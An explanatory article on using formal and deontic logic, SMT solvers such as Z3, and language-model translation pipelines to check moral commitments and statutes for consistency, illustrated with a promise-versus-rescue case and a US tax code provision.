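# Translating moral commitments into formal logic to check their consistency

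## Moral commitments, consistency and formal logic: the background

Formal consistency checking of moral commitments is a way to find out whether a person's moral views can all be true together. The person states the views in ordinary language, a logician or a language model translates them into formulas, and a program tests the formulas. The translation is the hard part, and the value of the method depends on it, because a contradiction among the formulas matters only if the person's views also contain one.

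A person's moral commitments are the principles they accept, such as "lying is wrong", and their verdicts on particular cases, such as "my neighbour was right to lie to the burglar". Most people hold many of both kinds, acquired at different times and from different people, and rarely compare them. Someone can therefore hold both views about lying for years without noticing that they seem to conflict.

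One logical reason to want consistent moral commitments is that if they cannot all be true, at least one must be given up, whatever the facts are. A more serious reason is that in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a person who reasoned strictly from inconsistent principles could justify any act and its opposite. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) makes full consistency of principles the first of three conditions a moral theory must meet to count as coherent.

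People also consult their principles to find out what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a theory that recommends incompatible acts in one situation fails to guide action, and so does a theory that recommends nothing. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow genuine dilemmas.

When a principle and a verdict clash, logic alone does not settle which to give up. The best-known method for deciding is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in 1971 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from considered judgments, meaning those she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would account for them, and where the two disagree she revises one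 or the other until they fit. Any judgment can be revised, however firm it felt at the start. Richard Brandt objected that beliefs do not become credible by agreeing with each other, so the result could be a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that the long process of revision makes the result credible. A consistency check does not depend on who is right, because it only identifies discrepancies, which *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes as the trigger for revision. Philosophers have also built formal models of the whole process.

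### Satisfiability, entailment and solvers

The simplest logic in which to look for a discrepancy is propositional logic. It has atoms, which are letters standing for simple statements, and a few connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then". A formalization is a translation of sentences into such formulas, together with a key for the atoms. Let b stand for "the bridge is closed" and f for "the ferry is running". Two lines are enough for an example:

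1. b → f (if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running)
2. b (the bridge is closed)

There are four ways to assign true and false to two atoms. Line 2 rules out the two assignments in which b is false, and line 1 rules out the one in which b is true and f is false. The remaining assignment, with both atoms true, makes both lines true, so the set is *satisfiable*. A set that no assignment makes true is *unsatisfiable*, or inconsistent. Adding ¬f ("the ferry is not running") to the two lines makes the set unsatisfiable.

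A set of formulas, called premises, *entails* a conclusion if every assignment that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Lines 1 and 2 entail f, which is why adding ¬f made them inconsistent. In general, premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable together, so a program that can test for satisfiability can also test for entailment.

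Such a program is a *solver*. Two atoms are easy to check without one, but the number of assignments doubles with each new atom, and twenty atoms give more than a million. A typical solver tries a value for one atom, works out which values that forces on other atoms, and backtracks when it hits a contradiction, so it doesn't have to write out the whole table. If the formulas are satisfiable, it can return an assignment that makes them all true, which anyone can check by hand.

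De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, applied a test of this kind to dilemmas from classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. They wanted dilemmas in which a character really cannot do everything that duty requires. For each candidate, a language model wrote one formula for the situation and one for each of two competing duties. The solver Z3 then checked whether the situation was satisfiable with each duty alone and unsatisfiable with both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. A candidate fails if, for instance, some course of action satisfies both duties as encoded.

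The encoding is crude in that it treats each duty as a hard constraint, a statement that must be true. But people often fail to fulfil their duties, and someone who breaks a promise still had a duty to keep it. Plain propositional logic has no special way to express that something ought to be true even though it is false.

### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator for the purpose. If p is a statement, Op means that it is obligatory that p. Op can be true while p is false, which is what happens whenever somebody violates a duty. The other two common operators need no separate treatment, because O and negation suffice to define them:

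- Pp (it is permitted that p) is short for ¬O¬p: it is not obligatory that not-p.
- Fp (it is forbidden that p) is short for O¬p: it is obligatory that not-p.

If p is "you park here", then Fp means you are obliged not to park here, and Pp means you are under no such obligation. These definitions are much older than symbolic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces them or close variants back to Ockham in European thought and finds them quite explicitly in Leibniz. Ernst Mally made an early attempt at a symbolic system in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work made the field a branch of modern logic. Current software such as *PolicyKG* (2026), in which language models translate institutions' policies, uses the same scheme. It has the operators O, P and F, with F defined from O as above, and applies them to sentences such as "Students must register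 before classes begin".

Op and O¬p together make the same thing obligatory and forbidden, but they don't formally contradict each other, because the negation of Op is ¬Op, not O¬p. Deriving a contradiction requires a principle that the definitions don't supply, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, or ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Standard deontic logic, or KD, includes this principle. Given the definition of P, it is equivalent to the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

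The step from "obligatory" to "permitted" is easy to get wrong in English. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, short inferences to judge as valid or invalid. Most of the models did worse on this step, yet they tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues treat this as a logical inconsistency, and it is a reason to leave the inference to a solver, which would treat both forms alike. But in one of their examples, GPT-4o was given the premise that you must look after your health and rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so, because the phrase implies an option. That seems a fair reading of the English. The operator P leaves open whether the act is also obligatory, whereas "can choose to" suggests that it is not. If so, part of the problem was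 a mismatch between the sentence and the operator, which a solver would not have fixed.

### Ana, the dinner and the cyclist

The difficulty of matching sentences to formulas shows up in quite ordinary moral views. Suppose that a person accepts three moral commitments:

- **C1.** You ought to keep your promises.
- **C2.** You ought to help someone in serious danger if you can.
- **C3.** Ana did nothing wrong in missing a dinner to take an injured cyclist to hospital.

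The person also believes three things about what happened that evening:

- **F1.** Ana had promised to attend the dinner.
- **F2.** The cyclist was in serious danger, and Ana could help.
- **F3.** Ana could not do both.

C1 and C2 are principles, and C3 is a verdict on a case. F1 to F3 are non-moral facts.

Few people would object to any one of the six, but together they seem hard to reconcile. Given the promise, C1 seems to imply that Ana ought to have gone to the dinner. Given the danger, C2 seems to imply that she ought to have helped the cyclist. She could not do both, so she was bound to leave undone something she ought to have done, which sounds like doing wrong. But according to C3, she did nothing wrong. Even without C2, there is some tension between C3 and the fact that she promised to come and did not.

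Cases like Ana's have a long history. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates objects to the idea that justice means paying one's debts, because it would require returning a borrowed weapon to an owner who is no longer in his right mind. The closest precedent is in *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930). Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident or bring relief to its victims by breaking the promise. He thinks he would be justified in breaking it. He explains that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which would be one's actual duty if the act had no other morally significant features. Helping the victims is also a prima facie duty, and in these circumstances it is "more of a duty". Someone who means C1 in this sense can accept all six sentences, because the cyclist can outweigh Ana's promise without making it count for nothing.

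Other people mean something stricter. Ross attributes to Kant the view that the duty to fulfil promises admits no exception in favour of a duty such as relieving distress. C3 is a problem for anyone who holds C1 in that form and believes that Ana promised. Some philosophers also think that both requirements can remain fully in force, so that the agent fails morally whichever she chooses. On their view, C3 would be false if Ana's case were of that kind. All of these people could state C1 in the same words.

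The clash between the two duties is not a contradiction as it stands either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that "she ought to do A" and "she ought to do B" can both be true even where she cannot do both. A contradiction follows only with further principles, for example that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. C1 and C2 pass her test, since there could be a world in which nobody is ever hurt while someone else is on the way to dinner. The definition is reasonable, but it is little help to Ana, who has to act in a world where the cyclist is hurt. The six sentences alone therefore don't determine whether her case contains a contradiction. That also depends on what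 the person means by "ought" and "wrong", and on which principles about obligation the person accepts.

### From hand translation to language models

Nothing so far requires a language model. Logicians could have formalized C1 to C3 by hand in the 1950s, and solvers have been able to handle a set of this size for decades. Such checks stayed rare because translation took so much labour. Somebody had to know the logic, choose the atoms, decide what each "ought" meant, and start again when the commitments changed. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) describes this work as a frequent bottleneck even in technical fields, where the English notes often contain much more than the formulas beside them. Law has had the same problem, even though it has public texts and institutions with a reason to pay for the work, which one person's moral views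 usually lack. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) reports that early formalizations of traffic rules relied heavily on manual work by domain experts, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) names the "knowledge representation bottleneck" as the major obstacle.

Language models have made it easier to draft translations of moral commitments into logic. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used Gemini-driven agents and human annotators to translate free-form moral answers into modal logic, the family to which deontic logic belongs. The answers came from three smaller language models, each told to answer three variants of a scenario from within a single ethical school, such as utilitarianism. They chose logic because inconsistencies in moral prose are often noticeable but hard to state precisely.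 When they compared the translated answers in pairs, they found contradiction rates from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario.

The high figure deserves some caution. Nokhiz and colleagues list mutually exclusive premises that lead to the same result among the typical signs of inconsistency. If that means a pair such as p → q and ¬p → q, the two formulas are satisfiable together, and together they amount to q. Two such answers might still show a model reasoning erratically, but they would not contradict each other in the solver's sense.

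*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) reports, from earlier studies, that language models fluently produce executable logic that is often formally incorrect. For that reason, experts in some legal pipelines validate a model's draft before anyone relies on it. A draft can also be correct as logic but leave out something that mattered in the text. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checked the encoding of each dilemma, not the novel it came from, and that the encoding could not express that one duty outweighs another. On Ross's account, Ana is right to miss the dinner precisely because one of her duties outweighs the other.

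## From written commitments to a solver's verdict, step by step

To check a case like Ana's, software has to turn a paragraph of English into formulas, run a solver on them and turn the result back into English. Systems divide the work differently, but most go through something like these stages:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text | The person's own words | A numbered list of single commitments and facts |
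| 2. Build a dictionary | The numbered list | Atoms, each with its meaning in English |
| 3. Write formulas | The list and the dictionary | One labelled formula per item |
| 4. Repair the syntax | The formulas and the solver's error messages | A file that the solver can run |
| 5. Test satisfiability | The file | "Satisfiable", with an example assignment, or "unsatisfiable", with the labels of formulas that clash |
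| 6. Derive consequences | A satisfiable set and one further formula | Whether the further formula follows |
| 7. Report back | The solver's output and the dictionary | An explanation in English |

Two research systems from 2023 set the pattern. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has a language model translate a logic problem into symbols, a solver do the deduction, and a third module put the answer back into words. One of its several test sets was FOLIO, whose problems were written by experts in natural English. With GPT-4, Logic-LM solved 78.9% of them, compared with 70.6% when the same model reasoned step by step in English. The English reasoning contributed to Logic-LM's score, though, because the system fell back on it whenever the solver could not run the formulas, which happened on a fifth of the FOLIO problems.

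In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) sampled ten translations of each problem, ran a theorem prover on each and took a majority vote. On FOLIO, GPT-4 did about as well with LINC as with step-by-step reasoning, but it made different mistakes. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for step-by-step reasoning. But it got only 60% of the problems whose answer was true or false, against 75%, and answered "uncertain" too often. Olausson and colleagues explain that the formulas often left out information that was in the English, but rarely contained anything false.

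If such an omission removes a whole statement, it can make a contradiction disappear but can never create one. Removing a condition from a rule can create a contradiction, because it can make the rule stronger. For example, "Keep your promises unless someone is in danger" without its last five words also applies when someone is in danger, so it may clash with a verdict that the original allowed.

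### From sentences to atoms

Suppose the person writes: "You have to keep your promises, and you have to help people in serious danger. But Ana did nothing wrong when she skipped the dinner she had promised to attend." The first sentence contains two commitments, C1 and C2. The second contains the verdict C3 and, in a subordinate clause, the fact F1. F2 and F3 are not in the text, so the person or the model has to supply them.

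The dictionary for the case needs four atoms:

- p: Ana promised to attend the dinner
- d: the cyclist is in serious danger and Ana can help
- k: Ana attends the dinner
- h: Ana helps the cyclist

All six sentences must use the same dictionary. If a model translated them one at a time, it might write k for "attends the dinner" in C1 and a new atom, m, for "misses the dinner" in C3. In English, m is clearly the negation of k, but the solver receives only the formulas, so it treats the two atoms as unrelated unless a formula connects them.

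This problem affects an example in the study of moral answers by Nokhiz and colleagues. A manager has to divide a library budget between busy branches and small ones. In the translation of one answer, spreading the money evenly is obligatory. In the translation of another, favouring the busy branches may be permissible. Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as a logical inconsistency because an obligation to do the first rules out the second. But none of their formulas states that the manager cannot do both. The person reading the formulas inferred that from the English names in them. A solver would have returned "satisfiable", because all the formulas from the two answers can be true together.

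*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) splits the dictionary into a *signature*, the list of symbols, and a *labelling*, which gives each symbol a meaning in English. It adds a *theory*, a set of background statements such as "no cube is a tetrahedron". Most work on the subject produces only formulas and leaves readers to guess the labelling. Without one, it is impossible to settle whether a formula is faithful, because Cube(x) could mean "x is a room".

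The choice of atoms also limits what later formulas can express. Brunello and colleagues give three translations of "Every student passed some exam". One uses a relation between students and exams, one treats "passed some exam" as a single property, and one mentions grades. All three are defensible, but only the last can connect with a sentence about grades. In LINC, a model turned "Nazi German politician" into one symbol, so the prover could not infer that the man was German. The atom p works for Ana's case but has the same limitation. If the person also believes that promises to friends are more binding than promises to colleagues, someone has to rebuild the dictionary to include who Ana made the promise to.

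For this reason Brunello and colleagues treat building the vocabulary and translating into it as separate tasks, each with its own errors. Some newer pipelines build the vocabulary first. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a language model first reads a whole policy document and writes out its variables and rules, then uses them to translate individual questions and answers.

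### What the solver receives

With the dictionary in place, the six sentences become:

- C1: p → O(k)
- C2: d → O(h)
- C3: ¬O(k)
- F1: p
- F2: d
- F3: □¬(k ∧ h)

The box in F3 means "necessarily", so the formula means that Ana could not do both, not just that she did only one. Translating two of the other lines already required decisions. C1 was about promises in general, but its formula covers only this promise. C3 was "Ana did nothing wrong in missing the dinner", but its formula means that she had no obligation to attend.

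A solver such as Z3 reads a language called SMT-LIB, which puts the connective first, so that `(=> p O_k)` is p → O(k). Plain propositional logic has no operator O, and the simplest workaround is to treat O(k) and O(h) as two more atoms:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const p Bool)    ; Ana promised to attend
(declare-const d Bool)    ; cyclist in danger, Ana can help
(declare-const k Bool)    ; Ana attends
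(declare-const h Bool)    ; Ana helps
(declare-const O_k Bool)  ; Ana ought to attend
(declare-const O_h Bool)  ; Ana ought to help

(assert (! (=> p O_k)      :named C1))
(assert (! (=> d O_h)      :named C2))
(assert (! (not O_k)       :named C3))
(assert (! p               :named F1))
(assert (! d               :named F2))
(assert (! (not (and k h)) :named F3))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

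The solver returns `unsat`, and the conflicting lines are C1, C3 and F1. The promise makes attending obligatory, but according to the moral verdict it was not.

The file cannot reveal the other conflict, between the two duties. Without C3, the remaining five lines can all be true when Ana ought to attend, ought to help, and does only one of them. The solver treats `O_k` as a name unconnected to `k`, so the fact that she cannot do both (written here without its box, because the file has no symbol for it) doesn't affect what she ought to do. Finding that conflict requires a logic with rules for O, and logics differ on those rules.

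De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues avoid the operator in another way, by using hard constraints. For Ana, these would be `k` and `h` themselves. Each is satisfiable with F3, but the two together are not, so her evening would pass their test for a genuine dilemma. But this encoding cannot express C3, which is about whether Ana had an obligation, not whether she went. It also fails if a translator adds the fact that she missed the dinner, because `k` and `(not k)` contradict each other whatever else is in the file. In a comparison run, eight of 130 model-invented dilemmas failed because one duty was impossible even alone, mostly because the premise stated a fact that the duty negated.

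### Repairing syntax

Models don't always write formulas that a solver can read. In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors, as did 38% of those by StarCoder+, a much smaller model. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, for instance Summer as a property in one formula and as a thing in another.

Logic-LM handles such errors with a loop. If the solver cannot run the formulas, Logic-LM returns them to the language model with the error message and examples of common mistakes and their fixes. The model tries again until the errors stop or it reaches a limit. On FOLIO, the loop raised the share of runnable translations from 66.7% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 79.9% to 85.8% for GPT-4. Among GPT-4's runnable translations, the share that led to the right answer fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. The likely reason, according to Pan and colleagues, is that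 error messages help make a formula valid, but a valid formula can still misrepresent the problem.

Ana's file shows how that can happen. Suppose the model writes C3 as `(not O_attend)` without having declared `O_attend`. Z3 rejects the file. The model can fix the error by changing the name to `O_k` or by declaring `O_attend` as a new atom. Z3 accepts the file either way, but with the second fix the verdict is `sat`, because nothing connects the new atom to the promise.

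The loop must also distinguish errors from valid results. If a program sent `unsat` back to the model as an error to correct, the model might remove the inconsistency the person wanted to find.

### Consequences and the report in words

If the set is satisfiable, the solver can also work out what else the person is committed to. Suppose the person reads the result and gives up C3. To test whether Ana ought to have attended, the program adds `(not O_k)` to the five remaining lines. The resulting set is unsatisfiable, so `O_k` follows from those five lines. The same test with `(not O_h)` shows that they also imply she ought to have helped.

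The order of these two stages matters, because an unsatisfiable set entails everything. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks explanations in bioethics and other fields and lets the user change the target logic. In one example, a feverish and confused patient refuses a life-saving treatment, and the explanation has to support the conclusion that you ought to give it. Before trying to prove any such conclusion, the system checks that the premises don't contradict each other. Otherwise a bad translation could let the system "prove" both that the patient must have the treatment and that he must not.

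The last stage can be mechanical, because each label in the solver's output leads back to a sentence. Some systems store the formal and plain-language versions together. *VERAFI* (2025) describes policy rules stored this way, an approach that Amazon uses in a commercial checking service. In Ana's case, a useful report would be: "You hold that people ought to keep their promises, and Ana had promised to attend. It follows that she ought to have attended. You also hold that she did nothing wrong in missing the dinner, which I have taken to mean that she had no obligation to attend." The final clause lets the person who holds these beliefs object to the translation before giving one up.

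### A conflict in the US tax code

Legal texts are a harder test than Ana's six sentences. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, studied Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home keep part of the gain untaxed. The limit is $250,000 for one person and up to $500,000 for a couple filing jointly. People who have to move before meeting a two-year requirement, for example because of a new job, get a reduced share of either the single or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable". The statute doesn't specify which limit applies when only one spouse has met the requirement.

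In the test case, the husband has lived in the house for years and the wife for twelve months when they have to sell because of her job. On one reading, the couple gets half the joint limit, or $250,000. On the other, he gets his full $250,000 and she gets half of hers, for a total of $375,000. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified the problem, so Yadamsuren and colleagues knew what to look for.

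The researchers divided the work among two language models, the logic programming language Prolog, and a legal expert. GPT-4o translated the section into Prolog rules and used the interpreter's error messages to correct them. GPT-5 then compared the rules with code Lawsky had published and helped revise them. The expert refined the prompts used to test GPT-4o on its own. GPT-4o found the inconsistency with only one of the three prompts, the one that quoted "whichever is applicable", and adding the Prolog rules to the prompts did not change that.

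GPT-5's comparison exposed four faults in the first Prolog version. The most serious was that it contained only one of the two readings, so it computed a single amount for every couple and could not show any conflict, although it ran without trouble. The revised program computed both amounts. The amounts differed whenever one spouse had between 1 and 23 months of qualifying time, and agreed from 24 months on. The program gave the same answers every time, and its pattern of agreement and disagreement matched Lawsky's Z3 results.

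Yadamsuren and colleagues conclude that the inconsistencies come from the statute and are not artifacts of the program, but their results don't clearly show this. To apply the joint limit, a programmer has to combine the two spouses' periods into one, and the statute doesn't specify how. The two readings diverge if the programmer uses the shorter or the longer period, but agree if the programmer uses the average. The average of 24 and 12 months is 18, and 18/24 of $500,000 is $375,000. TaxProf Blog's *SSRN Review Roundup Marks Reviews Lawsky's Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (2026) similarly notes of Lawsky's work that whoever encodes the section in Z3 has to judge how its parts fit together.

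Unlike a solver checking Ana's file, the program compared two readings of Section 121, each consistent by itself, and looked for facts on which they give different amounts. That is a good way to find out whether an ambiguity matters, but somebody has to notice it first and write down both readings. The study covered one section and one known problem, with one person scoring the answers and one run per prompt. Finding new problems is harder. *CLASH* (2026), which uses language models without a solver to search collections of policies, reports that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had shown that a method could find real, previously unknown contradictions.

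### What the verdict guarantees

When Z3 returns `unsat` for Ana's file, no assignment makes all six lines true, barring a bug in Z3. This doesn't guarantee that the lines translate her commitments correctly. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study wrong translations that still get the right verdict. For example, a translation may turn "greater than" into "less than" when both versions are satisfiable. They point out that no check based on the verdict alone can distinguish such a translation from a correct one.

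Suppose the model reverses C2 in Ana's file and writes `(=> O_h d)`, which means that if Ana ought to help, the cyclist is in danger. The file is still unsatisfiable, and the conflicting lines are still C1, C3 and F1. The mistake has an effect only if the person drops C3 and asks what follows from the remaining lines, because the obligation to help the cyclist no longer follows.

Singh and colleagues detect such errors by testing whether a translation is logically equivalent to an existing reference translation, and they train a model to predict the result when there is no reference. Nobody has a reference translation of a person's moral views. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) addresses the same problem in engineering by having a model translate each requirement several times and using a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. Persistent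 disagreement suggests that the requirement has more than one reasonable reading. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the versions could all share a mistake.

If the person means C1 as a prima facie duty in Ross's sense, the file needs a separate atom for "Ana has a prima facie duty to attend", and C1 should lead from `p` to that atom instead of to `O_k`. With this change, Z3 correctly returns `sat`, just as it correctly returned `unsat` for the first file.

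## Reconstructing moral arguments and their unstated premises

The six sentences about Ana were easy to number because each made a single claim. Most people argue for their moral views instead of listing them, and they leave out whatever seems obvious. Suppose someone writes, "Ana did nothing wrong. The cyclist needed her." The second sentence is a reason for the first. In the symbols of Ana's file, the reason is d and the conclusion is ¬O(k), but d does not entail ¬O(k). The argument also needs something like "a promise doesn't bind you when somebody is in serious danger and you can help". This is an *unstated premise*, a statement that the argument relies on but the text does not contain.

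Logicians call arguments with missing parts enthymemes. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give this example: the forecast is for rain, so you should take an umbrella. If r is the forecast and u is the advice, r alone does not entail u, but r and r → u together do. Few people would object if a translator added r → u to their argument.

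Moral arguments need more care because the missing premise is often itself a moral commitment. Suppose the person who defended Ana also thinks a babysitter was wrong to break her promise not to leave a small child alone when she went to help at an accident down the road. The two verdicts are consistent as written, but the verdict on the babysitter conflicts with the unstated premise about promises and danger. It would be consistent with a narrower premise that covered only dinner promises. Whether the solver finds a contradiction therefore depends on a premise that the person never stated.

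### DeepA2 and the choice between reconstructions

Rebuilding a text as an explicit list of premises and a conclusion is called argument reconstruction, and philosophers have long taught students to do it by hand. Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, trained a language model to do it, and later systems build on their work. One of their examples is a text arguing that it is unethical to destroy human embryos because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings. They reconstruct it like this:

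1. Killing innocent human beings is not permissible.
2. Human embryos are innocent human beings.
3. Therefore, killing human embryos is not permissible.

Line 2, the line most opponents would dispute, is not in the text. Betz and Richardson also give a version, which they consider equally legitimate, that replaces line 2 with a conditional: if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. Both versions are *valid*, meaning that the premises entail the conclusion. But the belief that an early embryo is not yet a human being contradicts line 2 and not the conditional.

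According to Betz and Richardson, a reconstruction has two goals that often conflict. It should be a good argument, which includes being valid and not circular, and it should fit the text. They use a passage about animal experiments in psychology to show how far these goals can diverge. The passage argues that if the animal is not like us, there is "no reason for performing the experiment", and if it is like us, we ought not to perform it. In the reconstruction, the experiment is wrong in both cases. This argument is tidy, but it replaces "no reason" with "wrong", and a person might well think that a useless experiment is only a waste of time.

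Betz and Richardson trained their model on artificial texts. A program picked a valid form of argument, filled it with content, and wrote a text that left out some premises and added irrelevant sentences. The model then learned to work back from the text to the argument. About 70% of its reconstructions of new texts were valid. When the researchers pooled 16 ways of getting from text to argument, at least one produced a valid reconstruction for virtually every text. These results are only partly reassuring, because the training taught the model to turn any text, even a fallacious one, into a valid argument. The researchers also acknowledge that DeepA2 had no way to check whether an added premise was plausible or agreed with the author's broader convictions, which is a more serious gap for a consistency check.

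### From peer reviews to arguments in general

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) added a solver and a feedback loop. Its engine, AAR (Automatic Argument Reconstruction), was meant to expose mistaken criticisms in reviews of AI conference papers. A criticism can depend on a false premise that the reviewer never wrote down, so AAR first has to make the premises explicit. A language model proposes a reconstruction with formulas, and a solver tests whether it is valid. The model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is faithful to the review. If the argument is invalid, circular or unfaithful, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times. The loop raised validity from 89.5% to 100%, and human ratings of faithfulness from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

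Criticisms in reviews are mostly short deductive arguments. When Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tried AAR on political, social and legal arguments, it often distorted them, for instance by presenting a generalization from examples as a strict deduction. They built a successor, GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), which works in six stages:

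1. *Fallacy detection.* A language model looks for fallacies. If it finds an error in the argument's logical form, the reconstruction should keep the error, so GAAR skips the validity test.
2. *Reconstruction.* The model writes out the premises, both stated and unstated, and the conclusion. Its instructions cover deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation.
3. *Formalization.* The model translates each line into first-order logic and writes a key. First-order logic extends propositional logic with properties, such as P(x), and with the symbol ∀x, "for every x".
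4. *Validity test and pruning.* A solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion and removes any premise that the conclusion can do without.
5. *Back-translation.* The model turns the remaining formulas back into English with the help of the key.
6. *Faithfulness judgment.* The model compares the result with the original text. It asks whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing, and whether any are superfluous. If there is a problem, the process returns to stage 2 with written feedback.

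In stage 4, GAAR keeps any premise that belongs to at least one minimal proof, so it retains an author's second, independent reason for the same conclusion.

### Contraception and abortion

Ryu and colleagues follow one moral argument through all six stages. Its premises are roughly that we allow contraception, that abortion is no different in effect because it too prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill is an even closer analogy to abortion. The conclusion is that if we allow contraception and the morning-after pill, we should allow abortion too.

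The model flagged a false equivalence. That is an informal fallacy, a fault in the content and not in the logical form, so the argument still had to come out valid. The model wrote six premises, including two that were not in the text:

- ∀x (P(x) → M(x)): anything that prevents the development of a potential human being has the morally relevant property.
- ∀x∀y ((M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y)): if two things have that property and we allow one of them, we should allow the other.

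The solver found the argument valid and removed the premise about the morning-after pill, because the proof from contraception did not use it. The original passage includes the pill among the things we allow, but the model had not written a premise saying so. If it had, the argument would have included a separate proof from the pill to abortion, and GAAR would have kept the premise it removed.

At the last stage, the model generated two objections to its own reconstruction. The first was that the new premises were too general, because they would also cover celibacy, which the author clearly did not have in mind. The second was that the conclusion had become "we allow abortion", a description of current practice, when the author meant that we *should* allow it. This happened because the key defined L(x) as "we allow/should allow x", so one symbol stood for both a fact and a moral judgment.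 The solver could then derive what people ought to do from what they do, without any premise connecting the two.

In the second round, the model used L for "we allow" and a new symbol, S, for "we should allow". It also replaced the general premises with two that mention only contraception (C) and abortion (A):

- (P(C) ∧ P(A)) → R(C, A): if both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar in that respect.
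- (R(C, A) ∧ L(C)) → S(A): if they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

This version passed every test. The separate symbols are a clear improvement. Someone who thinks society is wrong to allow contraception can now see which line to reject.

The narrower premises are harder to assess. Forced sterilization also prevents potential human beings from developing, so under the general premises we should allow it. If someone accepted those premises and condemned forced sterilization, the solver would find a contradiction, but it would find none under the narrow premises. The narrow premises therefore protect people from being held to a principle they never stated. But an argument from analogy normally relies on some principle, and if the similarity matters only for contraception and abortion, it is hard to see why it matters at all. It is unclear from the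 passage how general a principle its author would accept, so only the author can say whether the contradiction is real.

### Validity and faithfulness in the tests

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR and with language models simply prompted for a reconstruction. Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To measure faithfulness, the same model picked the better reconstruction from each pair. The last column shows how often each method beat GAAR, excluding ties.

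| Method | Valid | Comparisons won against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, no extended thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest validity of the prompted models and scored almost the same as GAAR on faithfulness. AAR's reconstructions were always valid but had the worst faithfulness score of all the methods tested. Ryu and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on GAAR's output. Its reconstructions were valid 95% of the time, compared with 25.8% for an off-the-shelf model of the same size, but the off-the-shelf model won 64% of the faithfulness comparisons between them.

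A human expert checked both of the automated graders. Of 209 translations from English into logic, 207 (99.0%) were correct. But the English being translated was the reconstruction, which already consists of sentences like "if A, then B", so the result does not carry over to ordinary prose. On faithfulness, the expert and the model agreed on 89.5% of the pairs when ties were excluded. With ties included, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

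The training data came from running GAAR on 2,850 arguments from debating handbooks, a newspaper column, debate websites and language models. In the resulting dataset, Arguinas, the reconstructed arguments had eight premises on average, and 41% of the premises were unstated in the original text. For arguments from the 2010 edition of one debating handbook, 52% were unstated.

### The connecting premise

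Any argument can be made valid by adding a premise. For arguments that are not deductive, Ryu and colleagues adopt a technique from informal logic and add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." If the stated reason is A and the conclusion is B, the added premise is A → B, and A and A → B entail B whatever A and B stand for. "Ana has red hair, so she did nothing wrong" becomes valid in the same way. The technique turns the question of whether A is a good reason for B into a sentence that a person can accept or reject. A solver can't answer that question by confirming that the argument is valid.

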